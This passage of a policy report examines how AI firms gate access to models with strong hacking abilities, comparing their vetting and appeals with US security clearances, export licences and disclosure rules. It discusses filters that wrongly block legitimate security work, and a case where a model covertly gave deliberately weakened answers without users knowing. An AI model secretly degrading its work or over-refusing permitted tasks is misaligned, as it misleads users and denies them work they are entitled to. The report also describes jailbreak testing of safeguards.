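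The public model still has the dangerous ability, however, so a user who gets past the classifiers can use it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat Fable 5's safeguards across many requests, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing such methods completely is probably impossible. It hopes to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them.

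OpenAI relies more on separate versions of a model. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work and to analyse finished software without its source code. OpenAI also tested how often its models respond to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. In results from August, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent of the requests, the version for Daybreak Blue to 2 percent and the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95 percent.

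The difference between the first two is tiny because almost all the refusals on these requests must have come from the model's training. In Daybreak Blue, OpenAI removes the filters around the model, but the model can still refuse because of its training, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. A customer with "trusted access" may therefore still be unable to do advanced work, although Daybreak Blue may still be useful to most defenders, who spend their time on easier tasks such as reviewing code.

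A third method would build the separation into the model from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network with small removable modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared core learns from it only some of the time. On general texts the core always learns, sometimes with a random module switched on, so it works well with or without the modules. The developer can later switch the virology module on for approved researchers and off for everyone else.

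The researchers measured how well the method removed knowledge by how much ordinary training would give the same performance. A score of 1 matches a normal model trained on everything, and 0.6 matches that model after 60 percent of its training. In a small trial with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on one whose module was off. A model that had never seen the second topic scored 0.65 on it, so switching off the module worked about as well as leaving the texts out. The team then tried virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and tested models with up to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A single training run replaced five separate ones.

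This would be safer than a classifier, because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the active part of the model lacks. The method is still far from a commercial product. The leading models are much larger than those tested, and the main measure was how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to whether it can break into a computer. The researchers also tested whether a little extra training could restore the missing knowledge, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. Hacking may be especially hard to isolate, because finding flaws depends largely on understanding ordinary code, which the core has to learn anyway.

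### How the government grants a security clearance

To get a US security clearance, a person must be sponsored by a government agency or an approved contractor for a job that needs one, and must normally be a US citizen. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate and people who know them.

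An official then weighs the results against thirteen published guidelines, which have applied across the government since 2017. They cover matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information, and each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Large debts count against a candidate, for example, but less so if they followed a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate dealt with them responsibly. Officials must resolve doubts about a person in favour of national security, which is the opposite of the classification order's rule for documents.

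Anthropic has published much less about how it weighs an application. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guidance gave five kinds of reason why an organisation might not get access:

- the nature of its work
- difficulty in confirming who it is
- the legal environment in which it operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to share access
- the customers for whom it ultimately works
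- the tier it wants

These concerns are sensible, but the list does not include the facts that could outweigh them. A firm in a country with sweeping surveillance laws can tell that its location may count against it, but not whether better security would compensate. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, though such work is the usual reason for holding a security clearance.

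Under the classification order, a person can see a secret only if they have a clearance, have signed a confidentiality agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires that particular information. The companies apply a similar principle through their tiers. Anthropic advises customers to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work the lower tiers still block, and to give no special access to staff who don't do security work.

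The government and AI companies monitor different things after they approve someone. Officials once reinvestigated people with security clearances every five or ten years, but now use continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert them to signs of trouble. These checks may reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but little about what someone does with the secrets they read. An AI company sees its users' requests, but may not know if one of them has been arrested. Its method is better at catching misuse as it happens, while the government's may identify someone under pressure before they do any harm.

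Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, far less time than a government security clearance takes. In 2004 Congress set a goal of deciding most clearance cases within an average of 60 days, but in 2024 a typical Top Secret case took about eight months. Two days is long enough to confirm a person's name and business, but not to learn much about their character or loyalties. A lighter check is easier to defend for a hosted service, which the company can monitor and switch off, than for exploit development, where the user keeps the exploit.

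The government also vets many more people. More than four million held a security clearance or were eligible for one in 2019. The government's slow vetting has not kept that number small, so a company that admits many users is not necessarily careless.

The closest equivalent for an organisation is a facility clearance, which a company needs before it can handle classified work. An agency or a cleared contractor must again sponsor the company, and officials vet its senior managers and examine whether foreigners own or control it. The hospital testers could not get a clearance through skill alone. The AI companies are more open than the state in this respect, because a firm with no government contract can apply to them directly.

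### What approved users have found

Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. Anthropic reported that Mythos had also flagged about 23,000 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. It estimated that about 6,200 of these were serious, according to Particle.news.

These numbers are a better measure of the search for flaws than of safety, because some possible flaws are false alarms and many real ones still need repair. OpenAI published a more useful figure in April, saying that Codex Security, its tool for scanning code and suggesting repairs, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws. In November it reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards.

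Tests of the same model show why OpenAI is cautious about who gets it. The model produced working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use such exploits against any machine whose owner had not installed the patches.

It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from choosing partners carefully. Large software companies have a lot of code to search and staff to repair it, so they would probably have found many flaws with any strong model. Their exclusive advantage ended in September, about five months after Glasswing began, when Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws, though not to write exploits for them. By then, the partners had had time to repair some of the flaws they found.

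### Who gets left out

Before the programs began, policy researchers had proposed favouring defenders in this way, an approach they called "differential access". They argued that a developer should consider which defenders would do the most good with a tool, as well as who might misuse it. That depends on how many people rely on a defender and how safely the defender can handle the tool. Weak capabilities could go to everyone, stronger ones to vetted users and the most dangerous to a select few.

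Small hospitals and town water utilities are the hardest cases for such a scheme, because many people depend on them but they may have no security staff and could not protect a powerful hacking tool. One proposal was for a trusted operator to keep control of the tool and test such organisations as a service. The companies have moved in that direction. Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs, now runs on Mythos 5.2, so customers can benefit from the model without operating it freely. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a program in which approved partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, build the company's models into their own security products and services. This reaches organisations that would never pass the vetting themselves, but it also lets established security firms sell what unapproved competitors can't offer.

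Independent researchers qualify only for Anthropic's lowest tier of access. They may check whether a flaw is real, but only organisations may develop exploits, even when the researcher is more skilled than an approved firm's staff. Anthropic can hold an organisation to rules about devices and networks that would be hard to enforce on one person at home. Still, the restriction is odd, because outsiders in this field have often found flaws that large companies missed.

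New and very small firms face a similar problem. A consultant who works alone cannot supply two qualified testers and would instead need something like an accreditation or a recent CVE credit. A firm that opened six months ago cannot produce a year-old registration, even if its founders are experienced.

Open-source maintainers are eligible for Defense Access, and the companies also help them directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and by April OpenAI's free scanning had reached more than 1,000 projects. Many maintainers lack time, however. Mythos flagged an average of up to 23 possible flaws in each open-source project it searched, and a volunteer working in the evenings would have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms before fixing anything.

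People in poorer countries have the least influence over these choices. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect favours organisations with a worldwide reach. Fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants, so in most countries even an attack that cut off the whole country's electricity would affect fewer people than that. Poorer countries benefit when Microsoft or a Linux developer repairs software they also use, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to search the code that runs a small country's tax office or land registry, and that country's own experts may struggle to get access. According to Yubico, OpenAI is tightening its limits on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", so an honest defender may be turned away because of where they live.

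## Refusal, revocation and appeal

Someone denied a US security clearance usually receives written reasons and can appeal to a panel inside the agency, although courts rarely review whether the decision was right. A company denied an export licence can appeal inside the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise rejected applicants reasons or an appeal in the published terms of their security programs.

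### Appealing a clearance decision

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in August 1995, requires an agency that finds someone does not meet the standards for a clearance to explain its conclusion in writing, in as much detail as national security permits (Federal Register, 1995). The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, and the agency must supply them within 30 days if they would be released under freedom of information or privacy law. The person can also ask for the full investigative file, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and request a review.

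If the review goes against the person, the agency must again give reasons and identify who decided. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. At some stage they must also have a chance to appear in person and present evidence to someone other than the investigators.

These appeal procedures have large exceptions. An agency head can decide the appeal personally after hearing the panel's recommendation. The head or principal deputy can also withhold any procedure by certifying that it would reveal classified information, and nobody can challenge the certificate. An agency's finding that someone has no need to see secrets is also final. The order states that its section on appeals "creates no procedural or substantive rights".

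The U.S. Code (2014) calls for minimum standards that let employees learn the reasons for a refusal or revocation and answer all the adverse information before a final decision. But an agency head can set these standards aside too if national security requires it.

### What *Egan* left to the courts

The main limit on court review comes from the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. In February 1983 the Navy told Egan in writing that it intended to refuse a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier gun convictions missing from Egan's job application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that the form had not seemed to ask about convictions more than seven years old and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. Supervisors supplied favourable statements. The Navy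 refused the clearance. Every job at the base required one, so the Navy dismissed Egan before its own security appeals board had ruled. The board later upheld the refusal.

Egan took the dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals. An official there found that the Navy had not shown its refusal to be reasonable, but the full board decided that it had no power to consider the question. An appeals court disagreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Navy by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had refused a clearance the job required and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to another post, but not whether the refusal was correct.

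In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials must predict how a person will behave, including under pressure from others, and may refuse someone who has done nothing wrong but has close relatives in a hostile country. Access must also be "clearly consistent" with national security. The board normally asks whether the evidence for a dismissal outweighs the evidence against it, and Blackmun thought applying this test to clearances would reverse the usual preference for refusal.

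*Egan* concerned what Congress had allowed one board to review. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) argued that the Court strayed from this question into the president's constitutional powers, and that officials have since cited the decision to claim broad and even unchecked authority. Courts can still hear some challenges, since later in 1988 the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims.

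Recent cases show how uncertain the limits of court review are for security clearances. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who claimed that officials had stalled a clearance in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints. Four months earlier, a judge in Washington had sided with a whistleblowers' lawyer whose clearance the government had cancelled without the usual process. That complaint was easier for a court to handle, because checking whether officials skipped a procedure does not require a judge to decide whom to trust with secrets.

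The government has taken a much stronger position in its dispute with four law firms that President Trump targeted in executive orders. Lower courts had struck down the orders, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported, but the parts revoking security clearances looked like the government's best chance on appeal. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer told the judges in May that they could not review such a revocation even if it targeted all Catholics or all Jews. If that is right, the procedures in the 1995 order protect people only while the president wants them to.

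### Appealing an export decision

Before refusing an export licence, the Commerce Department tells the applicant that it intends to do so and why, as far as secrecy allows. The applicant has 20 days to reply. If the department still refuses, anyone "directly and adversely affected" can appeal to the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, under the bureau's *Appeal from an administrative action*. The appeal must include a full written statement and arrive within 45 days of the date on the refusal. The bureau can hold an informal hearing.

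The under secretary runs the bureau that made the decision, so the appeal goes to a more senior official rather than an independent one. Regulations cannot be appealed, so a company that objects to a new rule can only ask the bureau to change it.

People who think a federal agency has acted arbitrarily can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that law, including its provisions on court review. An exporter can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, for instance by licensing speech without proper safeguards, or that they exceeded the powers Congress gave them. It cannot win just by showing that an official misjudged the buyer. A company facing a civil penalty has more protection, because the Export Control Reform Act requires a formal hearing before the department can impose one. The Bureau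 of Industry and Security evidently expects some disputes to reach court, since its rules cover how secret information is protected there.

### What the companies' terms provide

A company that applies for OpenAI's restricted security models accepts an addendum to OpenAI's general service contract. The addendum requires OpenAI's approval for access but sets no criteria or deadline for the decision. The customer promises that everything in the application is true, and any failure to give written notice of a change is a material breach, which, read literally, would include failing to report a new phone number.

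The suspension clause is the broadest. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to preserve the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business. Examples include suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more documents and adding new conditions. The customer must cover OpenAI's losses from certain kinds of misuse, but the addendum provides no compensation if OpenAI suspends a customer by mistake. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms in its main contract.

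Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision or a request for more information. Applicants can download a copy of their application but cannot edit or withdraw it after submitting it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. That advice is hard to follow without knowing which evidence fell short. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

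Changes to the program's web page have both helped and hurt applicants. In October Anthropic reserved the right to review, narrow or withdraw access. By December the page tied this power to activity that violates the company's policies, although the company still decides in its "sole discretion" whether to use it. The December page also gives much more detail on the evidence each tier requires, but omits the earlier list of five general reasons for refusal.

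| | Security clearance | Export licence | OpenAI addendum | Anthropic program page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of refusal | In writing | In writing | No right | By email |
| Reasons | Yes, as far as security permits | Yes, as far as security permits | No right | No right |
| Chance to reply before a final decision | Yes | Yes | No right | No right, though Anthropic may ask for more information |
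| Appeal | Panel inside the agency | Under secretary of the same bureau | No right | No right, but may reapply after seven days |
| Court review of the merits | Generally none | Generally none | Only through private law | Only through private law |

Approved members of Anthropic's program have had something closer to an appeal. In September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a new member, offered a form for reporting requests wrongly blocked by the filters, and promised that staff would review the block. Members could not use the form to unlock prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware or the software attackers use to control hijacked machines. Penetration testers also use control software in authorised work, so some disputes must have been about the rule itself rather than a mistake in applying it.

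Explaining a refusal in detail could teach an attacker how to pass next time, but some refusals can be explained safely. Anthropic's one-year registration rule for some small firms is public, so telling a firm that its registration is too recent would reveal nothing new. The clearance order requires as much explanation as security permits.

### Complaints about wrongful blocks

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's filters catch some legitimate work because it prioritized wide coverage over precision so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It planned to improve precision afterwards.

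Some users found it hard to get an exemption. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. Anthropic's application form sent the developer back to Cursor, which had no application process. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to large customers first. By October, Anthropic let users apply through other companies' platforms, but only if those companies had chosen to support the program.

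Security researchers have also objected to the method. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared it to the checks banks run on customers, in which unusual activity attracts suspicion. Offensive security work nearly always looks unusual by that standard. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a better experience, in which a researcher was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. It said that the block was correct and that public work, such as published research and credited discoveries, had probably helped. Researchers whose employers keep their findings confidential would have little such work to show.

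None of these accounts gives an error rate. To calculate one, an outsider would need to know how many people each company refused and have an independent way to tell which of them were legitimate.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

People can contest a refusal only if they know about it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. One paragraph covered safeguards on requests to help develop other advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the paragraph's original wording, which stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 openly handed hacking and biology requests to an older model, but if someone asked for help with, say, the systems used to train large models, it would itself give a deliberately weakened answer. One method was to alter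 the user's prompt.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users could not tell whether their requests were among those affected. A researcher who received a poor answer might have abandoned a good idea or reported that the model could not do the task.

The reaction was fierce, including from people who usually support AI safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a research group, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but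 called the secrecy a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which allows the company to release a model sooner with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The explanation is plausible, but it shows that the company had been willing to keep users unaware of a restriction in order to release a model sooner.

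The restriction itself stayed in place. According to the revised system card, users of Anthropic's apps can see when an older model has taken over, while developers who connect to Fable 5 directly receive a refusal that includes the category of reason. Anthropic warned that the visible filters might produce more false alarms. The revised card does not describe any way to appeal.

Anthropic also gave several reasons that users might have to argue against. The main concern in the card was that Anthropic might speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported two more: Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models, and the company did not want foreign adversaries to improve their chips. A university researcher who was neither a competitor nor foreign might have a good case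 against these two reasons but none against the concern about weaker safeguards. A category such as "frontier AI development" does not show which reason Anthropic had in mind.

### How much an appeal is worth

American courts have a test for how much procedure a government owes someone before taking away a benefit or right. It comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and has three parts:

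- how much the decision matters to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's own interests, including the cost of the safeguard

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed written medical evidence. The Court held that they did not have to offer him a hearing before ending them, partly because written medical reports are fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

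The test does not bind private companies, and it helps few people who want a clearance, since under *Egan* no one has a right to one. It is still a sensible way to think about access programs. A penetration-testing firm that is refused access may lose contracts to an approved rival, while a hobbyist may lose only a weekend project.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them are malicious. Screening correctly refuses 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the others. It therefore refuses 18 malicious applicants and 499 legitimate ones. More than 96 percent of the people refused are legitimate, because so few applicants are malicious.

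If every refused applicant can appeal and 90 percent of appeals are decided correctly, about 449 more legitimate applicants gain access and about 50 remain excluded. About 2 more malicious applicants also gain access, raising their number from 2 to about 4. The program gains about 250 legitimate users for each additional malicious one.

This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a tool that checks whether reported flaws are real, and the company can watch the restored users closely at first. It may not be worthwhile for a model that helps people test attacks on power grids, where one attacker could do more harm than 250 defenders could prevent. The workload looks manageable in both cases, since 517 appeals at two hours each would take one person about six months.

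The result also depends on who appeals. If every malicious applicant appeals but only a third of the legitimate ones do, the appeal process admits about 150 legitimate applicants and still admits about 2 attackers.

Anthropic allows applicants to reapply, but this doesn't fully replace an appeal, because many mistakes aren't random. If they were, a second round of screening would restore about 474 of the 499, more than the appeal would. But a new firm that fails the one-year rule will fail it again next week, while someone hearing an appeal could ask whether the rule makes sense for that firm.

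### What private law offers

A rejected applicant usually has no contractual right to access. An approved customer has a contract, but it gives the company wide discretion. Many American courts expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, which might help a suspended customer who could prove that safety was a pretext. But courts are reluctant to let that duty override an explicit term, and most of the evidence of a pretext would be in the company's own files. A customer who could show that a company refused it access because of race would have a stronger claim under civil rights law.

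Competition law generally lets companies choose their customers, a freedom the US Supreme Court recognised in 1919. A monopolist can sometimes break the law by refusing to deal with a rival, and Anthropic competes with some security firms because it sells a code-scanning service. But the Court has kept this exception narrow, and a firm that can apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to show that either is a monopoly. The two companies would take a much greater risk if they agreed to refuse the same firm, because the law treats joint boycotts more severely. In the European Union, a dominant company may have to supply something its rivals cannot do without, but proving dominance and necessity can take years.

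The EU's Digital Services Act has the kind of complaint rules that a rejected applicant would want. Hosting services must explain why they have suspended a user for illegal content or a breach of their terms. All but the smallest online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after such a decision, and may not leave the response entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

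These complaint rules probably do not apply to restricted AI models. Under the Act, an online platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, whereas a hosted model answers a customer in private. The rules also concern action against content users supplied, not the refusal of a new customer. European data protection law may be more useful to an individual. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone, that person can generally ask for a human to reconsider it. Companies do not have this right, and they are the only applicants eligible for Anthropic's higher tiers.

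### The example of Meta's Oversight Board

A company can create an appeals process that no law requires. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. Meta pays for the board through a trust and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts, but may reject its wider recommendations.

In 2021 users sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals. The board decided 20 cases, so an ordinary user had a tiny chance of a hearing. It overturned Meta in 14 of the 20. Because the board chooses difficult cases, this does not measure how often Meta is wrong, but it does show that outsiders with access to a company's reasoning may often disagree with it.

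The board has had more effect on how Meta justifies its decisions. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta had made it indefinite, a penalty not in its rules. Meta then set a two-year term and published criteria for restoring accounts. A similar ruling would be awkward for an AI company that reserves the right to suspend customers at its sole discretion.

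Meta still controls the rules that the Oversight Board applies. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States. The board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not stop them.

Unlike Meta's board, an appeals body for AI access might be able to hear every case, because applicants to a security program are far fewer than people who post on Facebook. But some evidence would be harder to obtain. For Anthropic's highest tier, which the US government helps to review, an intelligence agency's objection might rest on information that the government would not let the appeals body see.

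## Deciding whether to disclose a weakness once it is found

Even if a company turns away dangerous customers, whoever knows of a weakness its model has already found must decide whom to tell. Telling everyone lets defenders protect themselves, but it also lets attackers strike anyone still unprotected. Keeping the weakness secret leaves it in place and protects people only until someone else finds it.

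Security researchers usually compromise by first telling the people who can repair the flaw and publishing the details later. This works well when one developer can send every user an update, as OpenBSD's developer could, but badly when the weakness is in the mathematics of a common encryption method, because no update can repair it. Thousands of organisations have to replace the method in their own systems, which can take years, and few will hurry without a warning.

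### How the US government decides

Government agencies have another reason to keep an unknown flaw secret, because they can use it to spy on a foreign army or search a suspect's phone. The United States weighs such uses against public safety in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. Agencies may keep a flaw secret only if they have "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

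An Equities Review Board makes the decision. It meets monthly and has members from the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and keeps the board's records as its secretariat. An official at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, directs the process. Nobody on the board represents software companies, independent researchers or the public.

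The agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to seek a consensus, and if that fails, the board votes. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council, and the flaw stays undisclosed until the council settles it. Once the decision to disclose is final, the agency that found the flaw should tell the developer within seven business days if possible.

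The board considers how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it and how severe the flaw is. It weighs these against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police, and considers commercial interests and relations with other countries. It can choose an option between secrecy and disclosure, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may use it.

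Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*. He called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would not disclose the flaws they found. He also doubted that the flaws the government disclosed would be the ones its adversaries were using.

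If Joyce is right about that, keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm. But AI may weaken the argument, because when many people search the same code with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws. The board reviews each secret flaw once a year. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 2 percent a month, the chance over a year is a little over a fifth. At 10 percent a month, it is almost three-quarters, and a yearly review starts to seem too infrequent.

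The process has produced some valuable disclosures. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10 (Loomis and Scott, 2021, *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*). Attackers could have used it to read encrypted web traffic or disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own. Keeping flaws for government use also carries risks, which *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) illustrates with WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive pieces of malware from 2017. Both spread with the help of an exploit that the NSA had developed and failed to keep secret.

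### The exceptions and the published numbers

The government can exclude a flaw from the board's normal review because of a sensitive operation or an agreement with a partner, and it classifies the details of these exceptions. An agency that excludes a flaw reports it directly to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded. A foreign government or private company that shares a flaw under a confidentiality agreement may therefore be able to prevent its disclosure.

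Joyce promised annual reports that would disprove talk of "massive stockpiles". The Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contained the first published figures. In the 2023 fiscal year, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to developers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were earlier cases that the board had reconsidered, so the yearly reviews do sometimes change the result. The government did not know how many of these flaws the developers had repaired.

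The U.S. government also did not reveal how many flaws it had kept when it reported disclosing 39 in 2023 (Zetter Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure is the default, because the total could have been 45 or 400. In *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021), Kenway and Garcia had already criticised the process for lacking accountability, transparency and public trust, and partial figures for one year do not resolve those problems.

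### How Anthropic and OpenAI report software flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI first report a flaw to the people who maintain the software. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, maintainers normally have 90 days before the company publishes the flaw. If they fix it sooner, the company generally waits about 45 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the update. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, has no fixed deadline by default. The company argued that rigid deadlines put pressure on developers.

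A disclosure deadline keeps a large software company from ignoring a report, but it can harm users of a small project. Suppose a volunteer receives 20 genuine reports at once and can repair two a month. After 90 days, 14 flaws remain, and publishing them would mainly help attackers. OpenAI's approach avoids this problem but lets a careless developer leave customers unknowingly exposed for longer.

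Anthropic tries to avoid overwhelming maintainers by having people check its models' most serious findings before it reports them. Even so, by May 2026 some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. If it does, it will hold a growing list of unreported flaws. A thief who stole the list could use those flaws as easily as ones stolen from the NSA, even though Anthropic does not keep them for spying.

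In April Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports it was keeping secret. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and it does not reveal the text. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can calculate the code again and confirm that the company has not changed the report since April. The government's public rules do not provide for a similar check on the flaws it keeps secret.

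The companies' policies have no exception for flaws that would be useful in an attack, so on paper the companies favour disclosure more than the government does. But the companies wrote the policies themselves, and no outside board hears objections. The policies also cover only flaws the companies find, so a customer who finds one with a company's model decides separately whether to report it.

### The official account of the cryptography findings

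Late in 2026 both companies found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, and these policies do not suit such weaknesses well. At about the same time, Anthropic was quite open about some other cryptographic research. On 30 November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. It had first shown the results to the US government and to outside experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic said the results had no practical effect on today's systems, and outside cryptographers agreed that they did not threaten encryption now in use.

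On 2 December the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This type of encryption is designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and did not name the companies or the methods.

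Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes an academic cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, went a little further. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the finding to the Financial Times, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He also saw no immediate threat.

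Anthropic and OpenAI explained their part in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They also said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

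Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They promised to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on common encryption. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. Neither company mentioned a pause in research. Both defended testing their models' code-breaking ability, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

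### The reported pause and the proposed clearances

Reports of a pause come mainly from unnamed people. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such work. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

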